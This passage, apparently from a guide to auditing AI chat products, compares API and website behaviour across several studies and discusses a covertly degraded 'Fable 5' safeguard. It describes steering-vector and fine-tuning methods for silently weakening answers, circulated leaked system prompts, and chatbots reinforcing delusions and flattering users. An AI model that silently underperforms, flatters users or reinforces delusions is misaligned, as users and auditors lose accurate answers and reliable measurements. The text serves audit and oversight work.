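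The smaller audit also can't show how the safeguards affect harmless users, because every scenario was an attempt at misuse and almost any switch would look like a success. Anthropic could have run some of the main audit's routine-use scenarios with the safeguards on as well, since that audit scored needless refusals.

The card's separate test of harmless requests doesn't fill this gap. Fable 5's model switching was active during the test, and a count of refusals misses any harmless question that Opus answered instead. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of the requests and Fable 5 refused 0.01%, a difference within the margins of error. A count of switches on the same prompts would have been far more useful.

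In September, Anthropic examined the effect of switching models more directly, in about 720 investigations per model with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers, which routed flagged conversations to an older Opus model. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, and its other classifiers could block an answer but not switch models. Anthropic found that switching made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the older model was less well aligned. The older model was also less capable of giving dangerous help, so worse behaviour did not necessarily mean more harm.

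A user whose question triggers the filter gets a weaker model and, as an unwanted side effect, a different judgement about what is honest or acceptable. The effect was minor, and the comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of fallback. Still, it shows why a company shouldn't treat tests of its best model as a description of everything that carries that model's name.

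The tests closest to value distortion each covered only one condition. In June, Anthropic ran the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests for stereotypes about age, race, disability and other traits, on Mythos 5 without a system prompt. It gave no separate result for Fable 5 because it considered the added safeguards irrelevant to such questions. This assumption is probably right for most of the questions, but users have reported that a simple greeting triggered Fable 5's classifiers.

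For political even-handedness, by contrast, Anthropic reports only a test with the public system prompt in place. It sent 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints to Fable 5, which refused more often than other recent Claude models, mainly when asked for one-sided essays or its own opinion. Most of these refusals affected both sides of a pair, so they don't suggest a political slant. But without results from a run that omits the prompt, readers can't tell whether the extra caution comes from the prompt or the weights.

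### Separating two layers that affect each other

Two layers can depend on each other just as two instructions in a prompt can. A *two-by-two design* tests the model with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both together.

Suppose the imaginary hospital wants to know how often its assistant refuses harmless questions. The figures below are invented.

| | No hospital prompt | Hospital prompt |
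|---|---|---|
| Classifier off | 1% | 3% |
| Classifier on | 4% | 12% |

Alone, the prompt adds 2 percentage points to the refusal rate and the classifier adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 6%. The difference between the real rate and this expected one is the *interaction*:

interaction = both − classifier only − prompt only + neither
= 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 points.

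The classifier adds 3 points without the hospital's prompt and 9 points with it. A plausible cause of the difference would be a list of poisons in the prompt. A classifier that reads the prompt along with every question would then be slightly more likely to flag even a question about visiting hours. An AI company that tested its API without a prompt would measure only 3 of the 9 points that the nurses experience.

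An interaction can also be negative. If the rate with both layers were 4%, the interaction would be −2 points, because the prompt and the classifier would stop the same questions.

Whether the classifier and the prompt interact also depends on the scale. In the table, the classifier multiplies refusals by four with or without the prompt, so an auditor who compared ratios would find no interaction. Percentage points are better for counting how many people a product turns away, while ratios can be more useful for working out how the layers operate. The auditor should choose a scale before looking at the results.

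Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes about four times as many requests in total. It combines four uncertain rates instead of two, so it needs about twice as many requests per condition, and there are twice as many conditions. With 1,000 separate requests in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction in the example is about 1.4 points, so an estimate of 6 points would be clear evidence of an interaction. Sending the same requests through all four conditions improves precision, because differences between requests then largely cancel out.

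Anthropic's June tests nearly follow this design. The table adds Mythos 5 to the self-harm results described earlier, which show the share of conversations each version handled appropriately.

| | No system prompt | Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the extra classifiers | 54% | Not tested |
| Fable 5, with the extra classifiers | 58% | 96% |

The classifiers made no measurable difference without the prompt, since both figures in that column have a margin of error of 14 points. Anthropic left out the combination of the prompt with the classifiers off, on the grounds that Mythos 5 isn't available on Claude.ai, so it is unknown whether the prompt would help as much in that case. Customers can't use that combination, but a developer can easily test it by putting the same prompt in front of Mythos 5.

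Anthropic ran its September tests without its production classifiers, and the prompt still helped the new model nearly as much. The improvement therefore probably doesn't depend on the classifiers, but this evidence is indirect because both the weights and the prompt had changed since June.

The two cards also use the product names differently. In the June tests, "Mythos 5" and "Fable 5" differ in their classifiers. Where the September card distinguishes the names in the same group of tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the model with the Claude.ai prompt. A reader who attributed the September gap to the classifiers would be wrong, because it comes from the prompt. Auditors should record which layers were on in each test and ignore the product name.

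### Comparing DeepSeek's app with its downloadable model

Some companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can make a similar comparison. They can run the weights on their own computers, send the same prompts to the company's app, and see what the app adds. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a natural test case because both its weights and the app's filters restrict political subjects.

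According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters on the company's servers that monitor prompts and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan. Some of the censorship is in the weights, so downloading the model doesn't remove that part. That part isn't permanent either, since independent groups have altered the published weights to make R1 behave differently without retraining it from scratch.

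*R1dacted* (2025) focuses on the part of R1's censorship that is in the weights. It collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and sent them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 avoided the question with stock answers favourable to China in 12.92% of cases and refused in another 0.48%. This suggests that much of R1's censorship arose in the later stages of its training. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the prompts were chosen because R1 censors them, and almost any other model would look more open on them. A fairer test would use a list of sensitive subjects chosen without reference to either model.

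Censorship in the weights can also be partial. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how many keywords from each prompt appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. Across 99 heavily censored topics, the reasoning nearly always contained far more of them than the answer did. R1 seems to work through sensitive material and then leave it out of the answer. But the reasoning is often longer than the answer, so the count might drop somewhat on any topic. Repeating the count on uncontroversial topics would show how much of the drop is due to censorship.

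None of these figures gives the share of censorship that the app's filters add. To measure that, an auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Download the same version of the model that the app uses. Smaller "distilled" models carry the R1 name but have different weights.
2. Write sensitive prompts and matching harmless ones, such as questions about protests in several countries.
3. Send each prompt several times to both the app and the downloaded model, with web search off.
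4. Score refusals, evasive answers and missing facts separately.
5. Record any answer that starts to appear in the app and then vanishes, which points strongly to an output filter.

Suppose the downloaded model withholds 60 of 100 answers and the app withholds 90. The app's layers, including any system prompt, then account for the additional 30. The filters might also catch most of the 60 that the weights already withhold, but this test couldn't show it. If DeepSeek retrained the model to answer freely, the app might still withhold nearly 90.

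Only DeepSeek can run different weights behind its own filters. An outsider can build a rough equivalent by running the original R1 and one of the altered versions, each with and without an open guard model. Comparing the four combinations shows how much the content suppressed by the filter overlaps with the content suppressed by the weights, although a guard model built for another purpose may block quite different subjects from the ones DeepSeek's filters block.

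## Auditing the finished product from outside

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but the weights behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public. The closest an outsider can get to testing these models directly is to send the same prompts to the chat website and the API, score the answers the same way and compare them. Neither route gives access to the bare model, so the comparison shows only how far results from one hold for the other.

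Results from testing a chatbot through its API sometimes don't hold at all for the web version. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, a 2024 report on chatbots and elections, says that the web version of Gemini had election safeguards that the API version lacked. A researcher who tested Gemini's election answers through the API would have missed those safeguards.

### Making the two routes comparable

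Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford compared the two routes for seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, three sizes of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering school science, mathematics, common sense, expert knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They sent each question five times by each route and collected about 102,000 answers.

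The researchers spent most of their effort ruling out other explanations for a difference between the website and the API. They opened new accounts, kept the subscription level the same for each company, and turned off memory and chat history. Their software waited until every session had its model selected and its prompt ready, then submitted the prompt to the website and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update halfway through the study would affect both routes. They switched off web search for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website has no such switch, so they told Gemini on both routes not to search. The software typed the prompts instead of pasting them, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

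The paper says that every question started a new chat, but also that the 200 bias questions ran one after another with earlier questions still in the conversation. This contradiction probably matters little, because scores changed by less than a point when the researchers reran the bias questions in separate conversations on two of the websites.

Outsiders can't control which model weights run behind a company's website or its API. Wang and colleagues matched each website model to the closest name on the API, but the company may serve different versions under the two names or test a new version on some accounts. To look for differences between accounts, they ran the bias questions from three accounts per company. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. Chance could explain that spread, but the spread is about as wide as the gaps the study set out to measure, so the check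 can't rule out account differences of that size.

### Lower scores on the websites

API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than website answers, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. They were also more consistent, with two API answers to the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for website answers. The table gives the API's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the website did better.

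| System | All nine benchmarks | Consistency | Social bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 7.8 |

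The sycophancy test accounts for a good part of the 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues call a gap in accuracy. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points, and the gap on school science is only 0.3 points.

They also write that moving from the API to the website can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points on the average benchmark in that move, while GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 (with reasoning switched off) differed by 4.5 points on the average benchmark, in one direction or the other. But the older model scored 1.3 points higher overall, so going back would have raised scores slightly. A safer conclusion is that switching between the API and the website can change which model looks better. On the bias questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

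On WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. This gap looks more like the result of an unstable product than of a permanent layer. The published standard error implies that the gap varied across the five runs with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while random variation in the answers would produce about 4. Something else probably changed between runs, such as the account or the version being served. An auditor who ran the test once could have found almost no gap or a much bigger one.

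### Bias and sycophancy

For six of the seven systems, the website scored between 1.5 and 4.6 points lower on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). The lower scores could reflect more reliance on stereotypes, excessive caution, or both. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, and the right response is to say so. Others give enough, and a product that still replies "not enough information" is marked wrong. An accuracy score combines stereotyped and overcautious answers, so an auditor looking for value distortion has to count them separately.

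The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Researchers pair each post with a version told by the other party. A model that tells both parties they are right is agreeing with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27% of the pairs through the API and in 56% on the website.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the same kind of test with 1,000 pairs. They also scored the models' replies to 1,000 people the forum had judged to be in the wrong for softened criticism, reassurance and acceptance of the person's own account. Across all the measures combined, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic on their websites than through the API, while DeepSeek was less so. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and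 in 43.0% on its website.

Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That seems unlikely, because DeepSeek runs both routes, and a cultural influence on its model would not explain the 39-point difference between them. Different instructions or model versions are a simpler explanation, though nobody outside DeepSeek can check it.

The two studies got different results for ChatGPT. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both parties 24.2 points more often on the website. Wang and colleagues found GPT 5.3 Instant 3 points less sycophantic there, a difference that could be chance. Their sample of 100 pairs is small, but large enough to detect a gap of 24 points. The website may have changed between the studies, or the result may depend on the account or the exact wording. Klem and Peters, for instance, asked for a verdict with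 no explanation.

### Trying to imitate a website through the API

An auditor who could make the API behave like the website by copying its settings would not need to test the website. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using publicly circulated system prompts. The APIs' consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%, so the prompts may explain much of the variation between repeated answers.

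They did not explain the scores. The researchers calculated that the average gap across 45 pairs of system and benchmark went from 6.5 points to 6.4. A plain average of the 45 gaps they list gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so by that measure the gap did not shrink.

The sycophancy results show how unpredictable the method is. Each figure in this table is the share of pairs in which the model did *not* side with both parties.

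| System | API | API with circulated prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

Adding a leaked system prompt to the API nearly reproduced the website's behaviour for GPT 5.4, overshot it for Gemini and moved Claude Opus further from it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, GPT 5.3 fell from 88% to 63% with its leaked prompt, while the website scored 91%. That prompt was probably incomplete or out of date, or something else on the website offset it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out system prompts as a cause of the differences between the API and the website, but it does show that testing the API with a leaked prompt is no substitute for testing the website.

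Other settings made even less difference. Varying the randomness of word choice in four of the models did not significantly change their accuracy. Changing how long the models reasoned had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. These experiments can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, which include different weights, hidden routing and filtering of the finished text.

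### Long conversations with a vulnerable user

Benchmark questions are short, but some of the worst reported harms from chatbots developed over long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 scenarios involving mania, conspiracy theories or odd scientific ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each scenario with both models through both the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and the website by hand.

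Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
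| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high, and the difference is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The website's score for referring users to help, which weights each referral by its strength, was about 40 times the API's. That multiple is imprecise, because the API score is close to zero and the website score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5.

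The difference may come from a layer that exists only on the website. OpenAI had said it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happens on the API. If it happens on the website, some of GPT-4o's better behaviour there may have come from another model.

GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with slightly more harmful behaviour and less protective behaviour on the website than through the API. With only 14 conversations per condition, chance could easily explain the difference in harmful behaviour and might explain the difference in protective behaviour. The study is good evidence that testing through the API made GPT-4o look worse than the product people used, but only weak evidence that it made GPT-5 look better.

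Test length also mattered. GPT-4o initially showed far more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than on the website, but the two had converged by about turn 15. A five-turn test would have exaggerated the gap for long conversations.

The graders often disagreed. Their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.68 for suggesting help but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so conclusions about harmful advice are weakly supported. Both graders agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with each other. Swapping graders did not change the main results. The study also covers only one company, and Kimi K2 may not behave like a person in distress.

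### One endpoint, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with results from the same 14 prompts in August. Harmful behaviour outscored protective behaviour by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviour was ahead by a similar margin in October. GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison. The human graders also found protective behaviour ahead in October, but by only about 2.6 to 1. A change in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's API scored about the same in both months.

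OpenAI designed this API address so that the model behind it can change. Its documentation says it "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". This helps researchers who want to study the current product, but their results can go out of date while the address stays the same. An auditor who wants a result that others can repeat needs a dated version, which may differ from the one on the website.

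The gap between routes can change as well. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, xAI's Grok scored 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but most of the website scores were zero.

### Search, sources and random variation

Most people use chatbots with web search available, but tests often switch it off. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes, with search on and off. They used 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe and unsafe behaviour, and asked each question three times in every condition.

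| Accuracy | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Turning on search lowered accuracy in every case, but on SafetyBench it hurt the API far more than the website. The website scored 2.6 points below the API without search and 3.8 points above it with search. A safety score from one route with search off would therefore mislead anyone choosing a product that has search on. The two routes also cited mostly different web pages, with only about 4% of the pages cited for a given question appearing on both.

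Every comparison of routes needs to measure how often a route disagrees with itself, and the study does this. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question differed 8.9% of the time, two website answers differed 10.0%, and an API answer and a website answer differed 13.0%. Most of the disagreement between the routes would therefore have occurred even without changing routes. An auditor who asked each question once per route and reported 13% would have wrongly attributed this ordinary randomness to the website.

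Refusals were just as erratic. Only six of the 4,812 answers were refusals, spread over four questions, and no question was refused on all three attempts. If a product refuses a question one time in three, an auditor who asks it once will miss the refusal two times out of three, and one who asks it five times will miss it about 13% of the time.

### Are the websites more heavily moderated?

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested moderation directly by sending 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT by both routes in October 2025. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more strictly, but most of their figures are too weak to support this. The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, for which each judge considered one route's answer more restricted than the other's.

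| Judge | Gemini: website / API | ChatGPT: website / API |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

McNemar's test, described earlier for dialect pairs, gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty by chance. It gives 0.4 and 1.0 for the human judgements, and 3.0 and 0.8 for GPT-4o's. Only Claude's judgements exceed 3.84, but for ChatGPT they matched the human judgements 14% of the time. ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, so Claude may have counted extra caveats as moderation. A separate classifier labelled more of Gemini's API answers than its website answers as moderated, the reverse of the claimed pattern.

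The researchers also put added instructions in different places, using the system prompt on the API and the user's message on the website, and position alone can change an answer. They acknowledge that they sent no harmless statements for comparison, so they couldn't measure a false positive rate for either route.

### Where the studies agree and clash

The Stanford, Princeton and August studies all found that an API result is a poor guide to the chat product, but they differed on which does better. Wang and colleagues usually found the API ahead, Kirgis and colleagues found it far behind for GPT-4o, and Encarnación and colleagues found that the answer depended on search. Auditors have no standard correction for estimating the website's score from an API score.

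These differences are partly expected, because the studies measured different things on different models. More troubling, two studies disagree about the same model on the same benchmark. On BBQ with search off, GPT-5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better on the website in the Stanford study and 2.8 points worse in the August one. The Stanford team used paid business accounts, while the August team used the website without logging in. The teams also sampled different questions, and the August sample was evidently harder, with scores around 80% instead of above 90%. The August difference on its own is not quite statistically significant. Running the same questions from both kinds of account would show whether the type of account matters.

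### How many prompts a rare error needs

Gaps of several points show up in a few hundred questions, but classifier errors can be much rarer. Suppose an auditor suspects that a website wrongly blocks 0.10% of harmless requests and the API blocks 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, the number of prompts for each route is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

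Here 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The result is about 47,000 prompts per route. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 website queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their bot defences. At that pace, 47,000 prompts would take 39 days.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per route | Expected blocks | Time at 150 per three hours |
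|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.10% | 47,000 | 24 and 47 | 39 days |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 23 and 47 | 4 days |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 | 9 hours |

The expected number of blocks is almost the same in every row. Whatever the rate, the auditor needs roughly 20 to 25 errors on one route and twice as many on the other, so choosing prompts that often produce errors shortens the audit. With harmless toxicology questions, an auditor may find in an afternoon a difference that would take a month to find with ordinary requests, but the result applies only to toxicology questions.

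The formula assumes separate prompts for each route. Sending the same prompts to both can help, as it does with dialect pairs. In the best case, where the website blocks every prompt the API blocks plus an equal number of others, about 16,000 prompts would be enough, which would take 13 days. Repeating prompts doesn't help in the same way. Sending 470 questions ten times each gives 4,700 answers, but if the filter treats a question the same way every time, the auditor still learns how it treats only 470 questions.

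The same arithmetic helps in judging a study that found no significant difference. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference, which at these accuracy levels means a drop from about 90% to 83%. The gaps they found without search were under 3 points, so it isn't surprising that one of them wasn't statistically significant.

### What only the developer can settle

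An outside auditor can establish, without the company's cooperation, that two routes differ on a given set of prompts, that a subject is heavily blocked, or that behaviour changed between two dates. However, the company's terms of service may forbid automated testing of the website. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand because ChatGPT and Gemini stopped their software.

An outside auditor can't measure how many real users encounter an error, because the auditor chooses the prompts. Nor can the auditor see the score that led to a block, whether the account's history played a part, or whether both routes ran the same weights. All of this may be in the developer's logs. As described earlier, labelling a few hundred flagged exchanges is enough to estimate a 0.05% error rate more precisely than 39 days of outside testing would.

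According to Vadlamani and colleagues, independent researchers and users usually see only inputs and outputs, trusted third parties may see documents and run tests under controlled access, and regulators may also review logs. The most useful log request is narrow. For example, an auditor can supply the exact times and request numbers of 50 blocked prompts and ask which layer stopped each one and which model version was running. The company can answer without exposing any other user's conversations.

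### A plan for auditing the whole stack

The steps below use the imaginary hospital's assistant as an example. They assume that the hospital is willing to help and that the AI company may not be.

1. Set the scope. Decide which users and harms the audit covers, what standard the assistant should meet, and how large a difference would matter. The hospital might require that the assistant block no more than 1% of nurses' routine clinical questions, with no ward more than 2 points worse off than another. Choose the measures now, before any results can influence the choice.

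2. List the surfaces. Include the ward app, any web version, the AI company's API and its public chat product. For each one, record the model name, account type, region and known layers. Get written permission for automated testing where possible.

3. Build the prompts. Ask nurses, pharmacists and toxicologists for harmless questions from their own work, and have them agree that each is harmless before testing starts. Add ordinary questions far from any sensitive subject, harmful requests to measure misses, paired versions that differ only in dialect or job title, and some long conversations. Keep part of the set private so that nobody can tune the product to pass it.

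4. Fix the controls. Start a new conversation each time, send the same wording to every surface within seconds, and turn off memory and search. Then test the settings that staff really use as a separate condition. Save the full answer, the time, the model that replied, any refusal label, and any text that appeared and then vanished.

5. Plan the repeats. Calculate the number of different prompts from the smallest difference that matters, then send each one at least three times per surface to measure ordinary variation. Run the whole set again on later dates and after every announced change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) is a useful model for record-keeping. Its website charts how often moderation systems flag Wikipedia pages on each subject, and stores the date, the model and the exact version of the page behind every result. One of its charts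 switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and without those records a reader could mistake the effect of a new model for a change in policy.

6. Trace the cause. If the ward app blocks a question that the API answers, send the question to the API with the hospital's system prompt attached. If the block appears, the prompt is at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, test the hospital's moderation service and any text that the app adds. Where two layers may affect each other, run all four combinations of on and off. Send the AI company the request numbers for anything still unexplained, and record the cause as unknown if it doesn't reply.

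7. Write the report. Give counts and margins of error along with percentages, and keep misfires, intended restrictions and side effects apart. Include the comparisons that found no difference, and say how large a difference each could have detected. Let the hospital and the AI company check the facts before publication, and publish the prompts and answers except those that would help an attacker. Put the date and the surface beside every result, because six months later the same product name may refer to a different model.

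## Finding changes the user is not told about

An auditor can count only the interventions that a product discloses. When Claude Fable 5 blocks a question or passes it to an Opus model, the auditor can log the event and judge whether the question was harmless. If a filter makes the answer worse without telling the user, she gets a fluent reply from the model she chose and assumes it is the best the model can do.

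The mistake can spread into research. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 programming tasks, 25 of which involve training language models. The model can solve 80% of either kind, but a hidden safeguard cuts its success on those 25 to 40%. She measures 70% overall and publishes that as the model's ability. Another researcher, using the model to test a new training method, may decide that the method doesn't work. Neither has any reason to suspect a filter. Visible fallbacks can also lower a benchmark score, but the tester can report how often they happened.

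### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

Anthropic described a safeguard of this kind on page 13 of Fable 5's original 319-page system card, published on June 9, 2026. It applied to requests about building frontier AI, such as preparing data for a new model's first stage of training, spreading training across many computers, or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would not switch to another model for these requests, and users would see no notice that the safeguard had been applied. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording.

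The card listed three possible methods without explaining how Anthropic would use them. The simplest, *prompt modification*, adds or rewrites text before the model reads the request. For example, it might add an instruction to keep the answer general.

Another was to add a steering vector to the model's activations. A common way to make such a vector is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one trait, such as asking for detailed or vague answers, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model and v is the steering vector, the software replaces h with

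h + αv.

The number α sets the strength. At zero nothing changes, and at very high values the output usually turns into nonsense.

The last method, *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, produces the small add-ons described earlier. In one popular version, the add-on for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights (about 16.8 million numbers) has about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A developer could weaken a model's answers by using mediocre ones to train the add-on.

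Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers that had weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. It argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible biology and cybersecurity filters. But he wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier too. According to Understanding AI, others worried that academics would not be able to benchmark the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate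 reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by hiding it.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic's examples were much narrower. None of the reactions Goldman quotes includes a degraded answer, though affected users would have had trouble identifying one if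 the safeguard worked as designed.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests did. This ended the secrecy, but the restriction stayed, and so did Howard's objection. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust.

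When Anthropic revised the card on June 11, it kept a passage about the abandoned design. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic was tracking these failures because it takes seriously the possibility that its models can suffer. It reports that the launched version of the safeguard caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without it. That result doesn't establish how well the model reasoned about harmless requests that the safeguard caught by mistake. The prototypes show that interfering with a model's computation can do more than make an answer less detailed. A user who encountered one of these reasoning failures would probably have taken it for an ordinary bug.

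### Hidden and narrow, or visible and broad

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had chosen a hidden safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows immediately that his request has triggered the filter, and he can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, a visible filter has to catch the reworded versions too, and many of those resemble harmless requests. An attacker who gets no notice may never realise that he should reword anything, so a hidden filter can cover less ground, and the company can launch it sooner with fewer false positives.

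This reasoning is sound but incomplete, and Anthropic warned that its classifiers might produce more false positives while it refined them. But hiding the safeguard works least well against the rivals it was meant for. They could read about it in the card, write tasks with known answers, and compare Fable 5's results on AI development with its results on equally hard tasks in other fields. Assuming Fable 5 normally solves 80% of such tasks, the table shows how many tasks a rival would need in each field for an 80% chance of detecting the safeguard, using the earlier formula for comparing two rates.

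| Success rate with the safeguard | Tasks needed in each field |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 40% | about 20 |

The more help the safeguard withholds, the easier it is to detect. Finding 80 equally hard tasks would take some skill. A company that trains frontier models could do it, but a doctoral student with one failed experiment couldn't. A general audit would miss the safeguard too. If 0.03% of ordinary requests lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, average accuracy would fall by 0.006 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 700 million requests with the safeguard on and as many with it off.

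Each hidden error can also waste more of a user's time. If a visible filter wrongly flags 500 harmless requests and each user spends ten minutes retrying elsewhere, users lose about 83 hours in total. If a hidden filter wrongly flags only 100 but each user spends three hours looking for a fault, they lose 300 hours. These numbers are invented, and a user who barely notices the change might lose no time. But a lower false positive rate doesn't guarantee that a hidden filter wastes less time for users with harmless requests.

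### Whose work is in the 0.03%

Critics replied that a safeguard affecting a tiny share of traffic can still affect a large share of one person's work. Lambert agreed that the safeguard would affect few users, but he was concerned that they include people who help the public understand AI from outside the leading companies.

Anthropic's two figures allow a rough check, assuming that all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations were average users, they would send 0.1% of all traffic, and the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, it would affect 3%. Even then, a team that trained models might send a tenth of its organisation's requests but receive all of the weakened answers, so 30% of the team's requests would be affected.

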